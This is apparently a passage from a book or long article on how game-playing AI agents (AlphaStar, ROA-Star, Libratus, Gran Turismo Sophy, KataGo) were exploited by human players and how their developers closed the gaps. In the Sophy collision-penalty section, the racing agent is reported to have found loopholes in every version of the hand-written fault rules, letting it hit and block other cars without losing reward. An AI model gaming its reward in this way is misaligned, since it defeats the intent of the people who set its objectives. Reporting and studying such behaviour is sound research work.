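DeepMind tested the finished agents on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against players who had agreed to take part but didn't know when they were facing AlphaStar.

| Race | Wins in 30 games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 |

These ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked human players and in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races.

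The games showed how strong AlphaStar was against people playing normally. Because it played anonymously, it was difficult for anyone to study the agent and come back with a plan, whereas players in OpenAI's Arena knew they were playing an AI agent. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the tests did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play. They cut short the test of a half-trained version when it lost its anonymity after 50 games.

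Even so, some ladder opponents seem to have found weak spots. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, reports that Grandmaster players in the published recordings beat AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies. One was the *cannon rush*, in which a player sneaks photon cannons into or next to the enemy base early in the game. AlphaStar seldom scouted effectively, so it was slow to notice. *TStarBot-X*, by Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), describes another recorded game in which a human player hid a worker near AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar ignored the worker once it was out of sight, and then lost to an attack with workers and defensive buildings.

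TLO, who had joined the project as an adviser, also noticed that the agent with the camera sometimes missed something when he did several things at once. This fits the camera explanation of MaNa's win. MaNa said in October that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

The cannon rush is a surprising gap because DeepMind had tested for it. The researchers had trained a set of agents to follow 17 chosen strategies, including a cannon rush, and kept these agents out of the league. The main agents beat more and more of these strategies as training went on. But an agent trained to cannon rush may not do it as well as a Grandmaster who specialises in it, so beating that agent didn't guarantee that the main agents could beat the Grandmaster.

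### When exploiters stop winning

During AlphaStar's training, the main exploiters gradually did worse. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, and the results against the 17 strategies support that interpretation. But the exploiters would also do worse if the remaining weaknesses were too hard to find in the time they had.

Huang and colleagues saw the same decline when they built their own version of AlphaStar, and they interpreted it the second way. As the main agent gets stronger, an exploiter that has to start again from human play and explore freely may never catch up. Both interpretations can be true, since a main agent can be much harder to beat in general and still have a few serious weaknesses. A league makes the search for exploits a routine part of training, but once its exploiters stop winning, researchers can no longer tell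 from the results whether a weakness has been fixed or just hasn't been found.

The problem is worse for developers with less computing power than DeepMind. Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to copy AlphaStar's league for games of Zerg against Zerg. AlphaStar's league processed games about 50 times as fast as theirs, although it also covered more races and maps. Giving each exploiter as many training steps as DeepMind did would have taken them more than ten days per attempt. With shorter attempts, the exploiters could hardly keep up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as training continued.

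Within five days, nearly every agent in the copied league was building the same five kinds of unit. An earlier 20-day run with a different network had a similar result. The exploiters were looking for weaknesses in only a small part of the game.

Han and colleagues responded by giving some exploiters different starting points. They made six specialised models by training the imitation network further on separate selections of human games, each featuring a particular unit or tactic, such as the flying Mutalisk or an early attack with workers. An exploiter that started from the Mutalisk model, for instance, could test whether the main agent had trouble with Mutalisks without first having to discover them.

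Other exploiters no longer went back to the imitation network at every reset. Some continued from the past exploiter that had done best against the main agent, and others from one that was winning between 20% and 50% of its games, which was close enough to be worth improving. The team also added training rules that nudged the main agent towards important responses, such as preparing to build Hydralisks when it saw that the enemy was about to use Mutalisks. The developers could remove these rules once they had helped the agent learn, whereas OpenAI Five relied on its scripts during matches.

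The new league used a much wider range of units, and the main agent learned different responses to different strategies. It lost only one game in three matches against ranked amateurs, to a player in the second-highest league who used Lurkers, which attack from underground. The agent had learned to respond with Overseers, which can detect Lurkers, but it didn't use them properly.

An agent that trains too hard against one exploit can also become vulnerable to another. At one stage, a strong exploiter would wall off its base and then quickly attack with flying units called Mutalisks. The main agent started putting up anti-aircraft buildings whenever an opponent built a wall, even if it hadn't seen any flying units. An opponent who noticed could have built a wall and then attacked on the ground, and the agent's spending on air defence would have been wasted.

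### Giving exploiters something to look for

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, went further in 2023 with a system called ROA-Star, which played only Protoss against Protoss. They collected 193 strategies from human games and kept track of how the main agent did with each. Most of their exploiters then had to pursue one particular strategy until the next reset:

- *Exploitative exploiters* took a strategy that was already winning for the main agent. They started as a copy of the main agent and refined the details, to find out whether it could cope with a better version of its own play.
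- *Explorative exploiters* took a strategy that the main agent couldn't carry out properly. They started from the imitation network and looked for weaknesses in parts of the game that the league had neglected.

At each reset, an exploiter had a 30% chance of becoming the first type, a 50% chance of becoming the second, and a 20% chance of exploring freely as in AlphaStar.

Getting an exploiter to follow an unusual strategy was difficult. AlphaStar's reward depended on how closely an agent's build order matched the target, so an agent could score fairly well by making the common units and skipping the unusual ones the strategy depended on. Huang and colleagues instead gave credit for each correct item up to the first mistake, and trained the agent directly towards the item it had missed.

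The comparison covered six rarely used strategies. With AlphaStar's reward, the exploiters never learned to build the final item on the list. With the new method, exploiters that had completed everything else built it 50% to 80% of the time. All six strategies came from human games, so the exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward had the necessary information but couldn't learn to use it.

ROA-Star also addressed the lack of scouting. Huang and colleagues trained a network on human games to predict what the opponent was doing out of sight, and rewarded agents for scouting that made the predictions more accurate. In a test against one strategy that uses Stalkers, this raised the win rate of their AlphaStar copy from 22% to 52%. Against three other strategies, it rose by 6 to 10 percentage points.

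The researchers then trained ROA-Star and the AlphaStar copy for ten days each with the same computing power, and had each system's main agent play every agent from both leagues.

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its hardest opponent | 1% | 44% |

The copy won most of its games but lost almost every time to one opponent. ROA-Star had no comparable weakness in this group. The comparison is a little unfair because the copy had never practised against ROA-Star's exploiters. The copy also had far less training than DeepMind's original. Still, the comparison shows that exploiters with goals can find large weaknesses that ordinary ones leave in place.

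The fully trained ROA-Star then played three professionals who were trying to exploit it. They ranked between 19th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, and each played 20 games in two sessions a week apart. Huang and colleagues encouraged the players to experiment and let them study recordings during the breaks. Two of the players chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss.

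| Opponent | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 10 | 10 |

In separate short matches, ROA-Star won three games out of five against herO, the second-ranked Protoss player.

Huang and colleagues conclude that none of the three players found a strategy that could keep beating ROA-Star. These matches were a much tougher test than AlphaStar's anonymous games, and an agent with an obvious exploit would probably have done far worse. But they also report that ROA-Star started out ahead of all three and that its win rate fell as the players got to know it. Only the players were still learning, because ROA-Star's training had ended. Jieshi and MacSed finished level after starting behind, so they must have won more than half of their later games. Twenty games are too few to show whether they would have kept improving.

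## Libratus: filling in the poker situations that opponents reached

The professionals who played ROA-Star could study it between sessions while the agent stayed the same. In January 2017, four poker professionals could also study a program called Libratus between sessions, but Libratus changed overnight.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up over four betting rounds. "No-limit" means a player can bet any number of chips up to their whole stack, which was 20,000 at the start of every hand. Before each hand, one player must bet 50 chips and the other must bet 100, which is called the *big blind*.

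Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who all specialised in this game, played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days in a Pittsburgh casino. They split $200,000 in prize money according to how well each did. The university gave them each day's hands, and they spent the evenings looking for weaknesses in Libratus's play.

### Learning from regret

Libratus learned by *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a self-play method related to reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent usually learns from the results of the actions it took, whereas this method also calculates what the other actions would have earned. An action's *regret* is how much more it would have earned than the program's average result at that decision. The program adds up each action's regret over time and chooses actions with higher totals more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average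 of all the strategies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose a program starts by folding (giving up the hand), calling (matching the bet) and raising with equal probability. In one simulated hand, folding would lose 100 chips, calling would win 20 and raising would win 50. The average is −10, so the regrets are −90, 30 and 60. A common rule is to choose actions in proportion to their positive regret, so the program would next call with probability one-third, raise with probability two-thirds and never fold.

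### Too many bet sizes

Brown and Sandholm explain in *Libratus* that they made the game small enough to solve by cutting it from about 10^161 decision points to about 10^12. They grouped similar hands together and included only a few of the roughly 20,000 possible bets. Most of the included bets were simple fractions or multiples of the pot. The program solved this smaller game in advance, and they called the solution the *blueprint*. If an opponent bet an amount that wasn't in the blueprint, Libratus could round it to a nearby amount that was.

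Rounding a bet of $101 to $100 does little harm, but Brown and Sandholm point out in their *Science* paper, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, that a bet of $150 probably needs a different response from a bet of $100 or $200. Human opponents didn't have to keep to the list of bet sizes, so it left much the same gap as the item whitelist in OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot.

In this example with invented numbers, the pot holds 100 chips and this is the last bet of the hand. The program treats any bet from 50 to 150 as a bet of 100, and it calls half the time. Its opponent has a hand that is either certain to win or certain to lose.

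| Opponent's hand | Bet | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Certain winner | 100 | (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 200) = 150 |
| Certain winner | 150 | (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 250) = 175 |
| Certain loser | 100 | (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 100) = 0 |
| Certain loser | 50 | (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 50) = 25 |

The opponent earns an extra 25 chips with either hand by betting more with the good one and less with the bad one. A program that could tell the bets apart would call a bet of 150 less often and a bet of 50 more often.

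Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron described this exploit in their 2009 paper, *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*. An opponent only needs to know which bets the program treats as the same, not its strategy, and the researchers found a way to estimate this within 100 hands. They also wrote an attacker that never looked at its own cards. It first made a bet that the program treated as much smaller than it was, then one just large enough for the program to treat as all-in (a bet of every remaining chip). Because the program underestimated the pot, it folded too often. With a big blind of $2, the attacker won about $27 a hand, whereas the program would have lost only $1.50 a hand by folding every time.

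When the program instead chose at random between the two nearest sizes, favouring the closer one, the same attacker lost $5.66 a hand. But an opponent that bet more with strong hands and less with weak ones still won $1.50 a hand, down from $5.42.

Claudico, Carnegie Mellon's predecessor to Libratus, used a version of this random rounding. It lost to four professionals in 2015 by 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes a hand in which Claudico rounded down an opponent's raise. It then played as though it had put in about 7,000 chips, when it had put in close to 10,000. It folded, although it needed to win only about a quarter of the time for a call to be profitable. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, doubted that better rounding would be enough, because a program could cover only a limited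 number of bet sizes.

### How exploitable the earlier programs were

Shortly before the Libratus match, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much an opponent could win from programs of this kind. Their *local best response* method needs access to the program's strategy. At each turn it does the following:

1. It uses the program's strategy and its actions so far to calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible pair of private cards.
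2. For each bet it is considering, it calculates how often the program would fold, and how often it would win if the program stayed in and nobody bet again.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected gain.

The assumption that nobody bets again is crude, so the winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. The table gives the largest amount the method won from each program, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

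| Program | Loss per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

All four programs would have lost far less by folding every hand. Yet Slumbot and Act1 had just come second and third in the annual computer poker competition, where the margin in each match between the top three was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 there but did worse than Act1 in this test.

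Most of these losses came from the grouping of similar hands rather than from unusual bets. The 2014 version of Hyperborean lost its 4,789 to an attacker using only bet sizes the program covered. Lisý and Bowling then tested a program that distinguished every hand but covered only two bets, the size of the pot and all-in. A perfect opponent limited to those bets could win only 90 from it. Local best response, using 56 bet sizes, won 2,403, and random rounding reduced that only to 1,981. Covering every hand had left no room for more bet sizes, and the researchers concluded that poker programs needed a substantially different approach.

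### Solving the later rounds during play

Libratus stopped following the blueprint at the third betting round, or sometimes earlier. It then used a supercomputer to solve the rest of the hand during play, without grouping any cards. When an opponent made a bet that this solution didn't include, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that exact bet added.

A program can't solve the end of a poker hand in isolation, because the cards an opponent is likely to hold depend on how both players would have acted earlier. If the program simply assumes that the opponent has been following the blueprint, an opponent who plays differently can take advantage. Libratus therefore used the blueprint to estimate how much each possible opposing hand was worth at that point, and looked for a strategy that gave the opponent no more than that. (It could make exceptions for hands that a sensible opponent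 would already have folded.)

Brown and Sandholm (2017) report in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that solving for a bet size the program hasn't studied works much better than rounding it. In a small test game from the *Science* paper, the program had studied two of the three possible bet sizes. Its exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it rounded the third size, and 119 when it solved for that size.

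Libratus couldn't do this from the start of every hand. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), its calculation always had to run to the end of the hand, which took too much computation in the first half. So in the first two rounds Libratus usually looked up its move in the blueprint and rounded any bet the blueprint didn't cover. The blueprint distinguished every hand in those rounds and included many bet sizes, but it still had gaps. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the professionals made more aggressive moves early in the hand as the match went on. Sandholm thought they were trying to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus had the advantage.

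### What Libratus did overnight

A separate part of the program, the *self-improver*, added missing bet sizes to the blueprint during the match. The *Science* paper describes it as working only on the first betting round:

1. During the day, the program logged the bet sizes that the four professionals used.
2. It ranked the sizes that the blueprint didn't cover. A size ranked higher if the professionals used it often and if it was far from the nearest covered size.
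3. It selected three sizes, about as many as the supercomputer could handle in 24 hours.
4. Overnight, it calculated a strategy for the play that would follow each of those bets.
5. In the morning, it added the strategies that were accurate enough to the blueprint. Aupperlee (2017), in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, notes that large gaps sometimes took more than a day.
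6. From then on, it used the new strategy whenever someone bet that amount or something close to it.

For example, a bet size that the professionals used 500 times could rank below one they used 200 times if the first was almost the same as a covered size and the second fell halfway between two covered sizes.

The ranking in the *Science* paper uses only how common and how distant a bet was. It doesn't include which bets were losing Libratus chips, though Sandholm made it sound that way when he told Fortune (2017) that the program looked for the holes that were biggest and that opponents exploited most often. A popular bet could therefore get a new strategy even if it did Libratus no harm, while the self-improver would ignore a weakness unrelated to bet sizes.

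Libratus calculated a near-equilibrium response to each bet instead of trying to take advantage of these particular professionals, so the response should hold up against anyone who makes that bet. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, Sandholm contrasts this with the usual approach of modelling an opponent's mistakes, which tends to create new weaknesses in the program. One variant of the self-improver took more risk by assuming that opponents would always choose the new bet size in that situation. Libratus used the result only if they chose it most of the time.

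OpenAI's developers did something similar by hand in August 2017, when they added an early-wand build to the training whitelist after Pajkatt's win. Brown and Sandholm could automate the process because they knew in advance what sort of gap to expect. It was still slow compared with the number of possible bets, since adding three bet sizes a night would add at most 57 over the 19 nights of the match.

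### Weaknesses that disappeared

Libratus took an early lead, but the professionals fought back on days four and six. The South China Morning Post's *The world’s best poker bot is learning, now crushing humanity again* reports that they cut their deficit from 193,000 chips to 51,000. They then fell steadily behind. Chou said in Spice and Allen's *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (2017) that Libratus learned from the players whenever they found a weakness, and that "the weakness disappears the next day". Kim told Aupperlee that whenever the players thought they had found a hole, either Libratus patched it or they had been wrong all along.

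Both explanations seem possible for the players' boldest attack. In Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), Les says they had reason to believe that re-raising by one specific amount would work well. After day six they decided to re-raise with every hand, and they lost heavily the next day. Libratus could have prepared a new strategy for that bet only if the players had already used it often on earlier days. Otherwise, the plan failed against the existing blueprint, or the players were unlucky, which is what Les and Kim thought.

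By the end of day nine, Libratus was ahead by 459,154 chips after 49,240 hands, or about 93 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Over the remaining 70,760 hands it won at about twice that rate:

(1,766,250 − 459,154) / 70,760 ≈ 18.5 chips, or 185 thousandths of a big blind.

One would expect this if the nightly additions were working, but the players were also getting tired. Kim told Engadget near the end that he had been frustrated and had made a lot of big mistakes. The players also didn't have the on-screen statistics they normally use online, so during a session they couldn't tell whether Libratus had really changed.

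No experiment in the *Science* paper measures the self-improver separately. The evidence for real-time solving is better. Against Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 computer competition, Libratus's blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With real-time solving, Libratus won by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28.

Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and all four professionals lost to it. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that luck alone would produce such a result about twice in 10,000 matches. Their calculation treats the hands as independent, which isn't quite right because both sides were adapting, but they consider the victory unambiguous given the margin and the number of hands.

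Even so, Libratus was probably exploitable. Brown told Card Player that an updated program could in theory beat it by as much as 50 big blinds per 100 hands. That is 500 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than three times what Libratus won from the professionals.

### Later poker programs

Other researchers had meanwhile developed DeepStack, which solved for the opponent's exact bet in every round. It could do this early in the hand because it looked only part of the way ahead and used a neural network to estimate the value of what came next. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* introduced another way to stop the calculation early, and a program using it beat earlier leading programs with far less computing power. Looking only part of the way ahead later also helped make strong six-player poker programs possible.

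Programs that can work out a response to any bet when it is made have much less need to collect missing bet sizes overnight. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes random rounding as "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound" and calls the older approach, which relied on a simplified game and rounding, "mostly obsolete".

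## Gran Turismo Sophy: changes between a lost race and a won one

Unlike Libratus's developers, who knew in advance that opponents would look for missing bet sizes, Sony AI (Sony's AI research company) learned what its racing agent was missing by losing to people. It then had 111 days to fix the agent before a rematch.

Gran Turismo Sophy is an agent that drives in the realistic PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo Sport. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain that it learned by reinforcement learning, without imitating human driving. Ten times a second, it chose how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. It was rewarded for progress along the track and penalized for leaving the course, hitting walls or sliding.

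This made Sophy fast but didn't teach it to race. Behind a quick opponent, it could collect plenty of reward by following and never risking a pass. The developers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. Without the penalty, Sophy could have kept collecting the new reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car.

### Faster alone, beaten in traffic

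The first event took place on July 2, 2021. In the time trials, three top drivers each tried to beat Sophy's lap time on one track, with a "ghost" of its car on screen to follow.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap | Sophy's lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

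Sophy won all three. (Gallo later got down to 114.181 seconds, slightly quicker than the lap that had beaten him.)

In the team races, four copies of Sophy drove against four of the world's best players. A win was worth 10 points and last place was worth 1, and points were doubled at Sarthe. The same drivers returned for the rematch on October 21. The table splits the July totals using the finishing positions in Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022).

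| | July: humans | July: Sophy | October: humans | October: Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore | 38 | 40 | 24 | 54 |
| Sarthe | 48 | 30 | 28 | 50 |
| Total | 86 | 70 | 52 | 104 |

Sophy lost the July event at Sarthe, a track with long straights and speeds above 300 km/h. It had qualified with a lap almost 1.5 seconds faster than any human's. But in the race, its leading car spent most of the time about a second behind the human in second place and caught up only on the last lap.

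### What went wrong at Sarthe

One of the four cars spun off the track on lap 6. In July, Sophy had separate policies for driving alone and for driving in traffic, and the logs showed that this car had switched between them mid-corner. The traffic policy took that corner more cautiously and couldn't control a car already going at the solo policy's speed.

Sophy also slowed down unnecessarily when another car was 40 to 80 metres ahead, too far away to hit. The car that had spun later set the fastest lap of the night, when it had the track to itself. Sony AI found that training had included very few cases with a gap of this size. Sophy had come to rely too much on an input that showed only whether any car was within 75 metres ahead, although other inputs gave the exact distance and speed of nearby opponents.

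On the last lap, a Sophy car overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place. Yamanaka followed closely and retook the place on the next straight, where, according to the logs, Sophy braked and let him by. Its training opponents had been too slow to challenge it once it was ahead, so it had little practice at defending a position.

Only the braking looks much like an exploit, because someone who knew that Sophy braked when challenged could have challenged it at every opportunity. The spin didn't depend on an opponent, and there is no sign that the drivers knew about the hesitation.

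### Many changes, one rematch

| What changed | Between July and October |
|---|---|
| Training opponents | Stronger agents that also drove cleanly |
| Practice situations | More racing and less solo driving; new exercises in catching a car 30 to 70 metres ahead |
| Reward | "Small modifications", which the paper doesn't specify |
| Network | One policy with four layers replaced two policies with two layers each |
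| Inputs | The signals for "a car somewhere ahead" and "a car somewhere behind" were gone |
| Learning settings | Sophy learned from seven steps of actual reward at a time, up from five, plus other tuning |

Wurman and colleagues list most of these changes in a single sentence and don't report racing a version with only some of them, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement.

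The team also changed how it chose its agents. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies, and after July the team added tests that recreated the failures at Sarthe. One test placed an opponent about 60 metres ahead, and the team discarded policies that slowed down or braked. Better selection could have removed some of the weaknesses even if the changes to training had done little.

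The paper reports experiments that removed or replaced some ingredients of the October agent. The clearest is the one on training opponents. *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (MacAlpine, MacGlashan and Devlic, 2022) describes how the team trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them in teams of four against the October Sophy.

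| Training opponents | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the game's built-in drivers | Middling scores and many collisions |
| Agents prone to causing accidents | Few points, because the agents learned to keep away from other cars |
| Built-in drivers and well-behaved agents | The best scores and the fewest questionable collisions |

This is good evidence that the choice of opponents matters, but it doesn't compare July's opponents with October's. The published experiments also don't isolate the effects of the new catching-up exercises, the removed signals or the merged network.

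The rematch is decent evidence that the combined changes worked, because the drivers, cars and tracks were the same. At Sarthe, the Sophy car that started in front hit a human driver in the first corners and fell to last. By lap 4 it was challenging Yamanaka for the lead, close to where he had made his pass in July. This time Sophy didn't yield when the cars were nearly wheel to wheel, and it won. But the drivers had little chance to search for new weaknesses in only three races. Wurman and colleagues acknowledge that Sophy still passed at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving the other driver enough room to pass it back.

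### Starting practice in the right place

Ordinary self-play was a poor fit for racing because an opponent's mistake, which normally helps you in chess, can get you penalised. A person entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. If Sophy has practised only against copies of itself, it isn't prepared for this, so it runs into the other car and gets a penalty.

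Some skills also depend on opponents creating the right situation, which Wurman and colleagues call the *exposure problem*. To make a *slipstream pass* on a long straight, a driver follows closely behind another car, where there is less air resistance, and uses the extra speed to pass. The chance may come up a few times in a race or not at all. If every training opponent keeps right, Sophy learns to pass on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left.

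A rough calculation shows how little practice full races would provide. Seven laps of Sarthe take about 1,365 seconds, in which Sophy makes 13,650 decisions. Suppose it gets two chances at a slipstream pass, each lasting ten seconds. That makes 200 decisions, or 1.5% of the race. Each update to Sophy's network used 1,024 remembered moments, so about 15 of them would involve slipstreaming. If the developers instead reserved 10% of each update for slipstream exercises, there would be about 102. (The two chances and the 10% are invented.)

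The team's answer was to start training episodes just before the skill was needed. A retired competitive driver picked out a few important situations on each track, and the developers built exercises around them:

- **Slipstream passes.** Sophy started behind one opponent on a straight. Simple steering programs kept some of these opponents on a chosen path, for instance along the left side, so that Sophy had to learn to pass on both sides.
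- **Race starts.** Eight cars lined up on the grid, and Sophy practised from every position. A real race has only one start, and scattering cars at random around the track would almost never produce an evenly spaced grid.
- **Difficult corners.** Sophy entered a tricky section, such as Sarthe's final chicane (a quick series of tight turns), with other cars around it.

Each exercise ended soon after the relevant stretch of track, so Sophy could try again without driving the rest of the race. The developers varied positions, speeds and opponents, much as OpenAI had randomised starting conditions in Dota 2. KataGo's developers later gave their Go agent similar practice with hand-made positions.

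Even with the exercises, Sophy often lost a skill from one stage of training to the next. The program stored recent driving in a memory and trained on random samples from it, and small imbalances in those samples often caused the losses. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) explains that the team divided the memory into a separate table for each skill or group of exercises and drew a fixed share of the data for every update from each table.

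Wurman and colleagues measured the effect of these ideas by racing altered versions of the October agent against a slightly weaker Sophy. A score of 19.5 would be a tie.

| Version | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Full training | 19.73 |
| No opponents on chosen paths | 19.41 |
| No slipstream exercises | 18.57 |
| No slipstream exercises and a single memory table | 16.73 |
| No reward for passing | 14.88 |

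The slipstream exercises added about one point, and separate tables seem to have mattered more. The difference between the top two rows is too small to mean much, but a team score could easily fail to reflect the benefit of learning to pass on both sides, which would matter mainly against an opponent who deliberately blocked the usual side.

Someone has to know which situations to include in exercises like these. The team partly automated that choice at Sarthe. Whenever Sophy lost control of its car during a test, the program saved the moment just before and started new exercises from it. Human testers found other gaps. Sony AI reports that some agents timidly moved aside if a person lunged at them from a safe distance, and that other agents had never lunged at them this way in training.

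### How much to punish a collision

Race officials, called stewards, decide who is to blame for a collision, and their rules leave a lot to judgement. The game's signal to Sophy showed only that two cars had touched. The developers had to turn this into a penalty that discouraged reckless driving without making Sophy too cautious around other cars.

**An example with invented numbers** shows why the size of the penalty matters. Sophy is side by side with an opponent and has three options. Holding its line is worth 0 and carries a 5% risk of contact. Forcing its way past gains 11 points but carries a 60% risk. Giving way loses 2 points and carries no risk. Subtracting the expected penalty gives these averages:

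| Penalty for contact | Force past | Hold line | Give way | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | −0.5 | −2 | Force past |
| 30 | −7 | −1.5 | −2 | Hold line |
| 50 | −19 | −2.5 | −2 | Give way |

Any penalty between 20 and 40 produces sensible driving. But a clumsier agent might have a 15% risk when it holds its line and a 70% risk when it forces its way past. It would force its way past if the penalty were below about 18.6 and give way if the penalty were higher. No penalty would make it hold its line, so the developers would have to improve its driving first.

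Sophy's early agents lost reward for any collision, whoever caused it, and were sometimes so cautious that they gave way when an opponent approached. To demonstrate the effect, the developers trained an agent with a very large collision penalty. It pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove on alone.

The team then tried to penalise only collisions that were Sophy's fault. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand. MacAlpine and colleagues say Sophy found loopholes in every version of the rules, which let it hit other cars without losing reward. Just over a week before the July event, it was shoving opponents and blocking them so aggressively that expert players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, said officials would disqualify it.

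In the remaining week, the developers settled on a combination of penalties:

- a small penalty for any contact, which closed the loopholes;
- a penalty for hitting a car from behind, proportional to the square of the difference in speed, so that a bump at 10 metres per second cost 25 times as much as one at 2;
- at Sarthe, an extra penalty for collisions that were probably Sophy's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

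The penalty for any contact no longer made Sophy as timid as before. MacAlpine and colleagues attribute this to Sophy's better driving around other cars and to better training opponents, which fits the example above. When the team later removed parts of the penalty from the October agent, the agent became much more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards found every such version far too unsporting.

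Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends that Sophy lost in July because it had become too timid (*Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*). The last-minute penalties may have contributed, but after investigating, Sony AI attributed the loss to slow training opponents and gaps in Sophy's practice. The October agent didn't race noticeably more cleanly. At Sarthe, its cars received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

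### Sophy in players' hands

Sony AI released Sophy in February 2023 as a limited-time mode in Gran Turismo 7. *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (Sony AI, 2026) describes its growth from four circuits to a permanent version in November 2023, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. Sophy 2.1, released in March 2025, let players set up their own races and modify the cars. Sophy 3.0 arrived in December 2025 as part of a paid expansion.

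Modified cars created a huge number of new situations. The developers gave Sophy information about each car's setup, and the training program automatically gave it more practice with cars or parts of a race that were difficult for it. They also tested it on cars with swapped engines, which easily produce extreme cases. In GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy 2.1*, researcher Kaushik Subramanian admits that players can still build cars that Sophy can't drive.

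Players have reported other failures. One wrote in GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo 7 Custom Race thread* that Sophy had the same trouble leaving the pits in all ten of his attempts at a race. Another player dismissed it as an edge case. An opponent could plan around a failure that regular. Sony AI's 2026 history of the project doesn't mention the problem.

Complaints that Sophy is too easy are harder to interpret. A player in the forum thread *Gran Turismo Sophy* found version 2.0 several seconds a lap slower than the 2023 preview and too willing to let people pass. In *GT7 Power Pack AI Too Easy?*, another player found Sophy 3.0 slower and less aggressive than the hardest setting in custom races, though a reply pointed to races that were very hard. The lack of difficulty could be a weakness left over from training, but some of it may be deliberate, because Sony AI now wants Sophy to be fun for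 beginners as well as experts.

The original agent saw each opponent as a single point and couldn't tell which way that opponent's car was facing. A newer agent that uses camera images can, and Sony AI reports that it outperformed the original Sophy on a Tokyo track. To reduce the work of designing rewards, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) presents a system that uses AI models to turn a written description of the desired driving into a reward function. The system also trained agents to race in reverse, though the researchers couldn't say how close to optimal the driving was.

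## KataGo: an exploit that survived repeated fixes

Sony's developers had Sophy practise situations that full races rarely produce. The developers of KataGo, an open-source Go program, similarly start some of its training games from hand-made positions. This has worked well for one weakness but much less well for another.

David Wu published KataGo in 2019 and is still its main developer. The program uses self-play and search much as AlphaZero does. Since November 2020, volunteers have generated the training games on their own computers, and KataGo's training page listed more than 95 million of them by July 2026. Researchers measure the program's search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that the June 2022 version was comparable to one of Europe's top 100 players when it used no search, and much stronger than the best humans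 when it used 4,096 visits.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

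### The flying dagger

Mi Yuting's *flying dagger* is an opening pattern in the corner of the board with many complicated branches. Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector, wrote in *Flying dagger tesujis* that some of its lines are very difficult, or even "outright blind spots", for AI programs that train without aid. As with OpenAI Five and Roshan, self-play probably has trouble correcting these weaknesses because both copies of the program avoid a line that they wrongly rate as bad.

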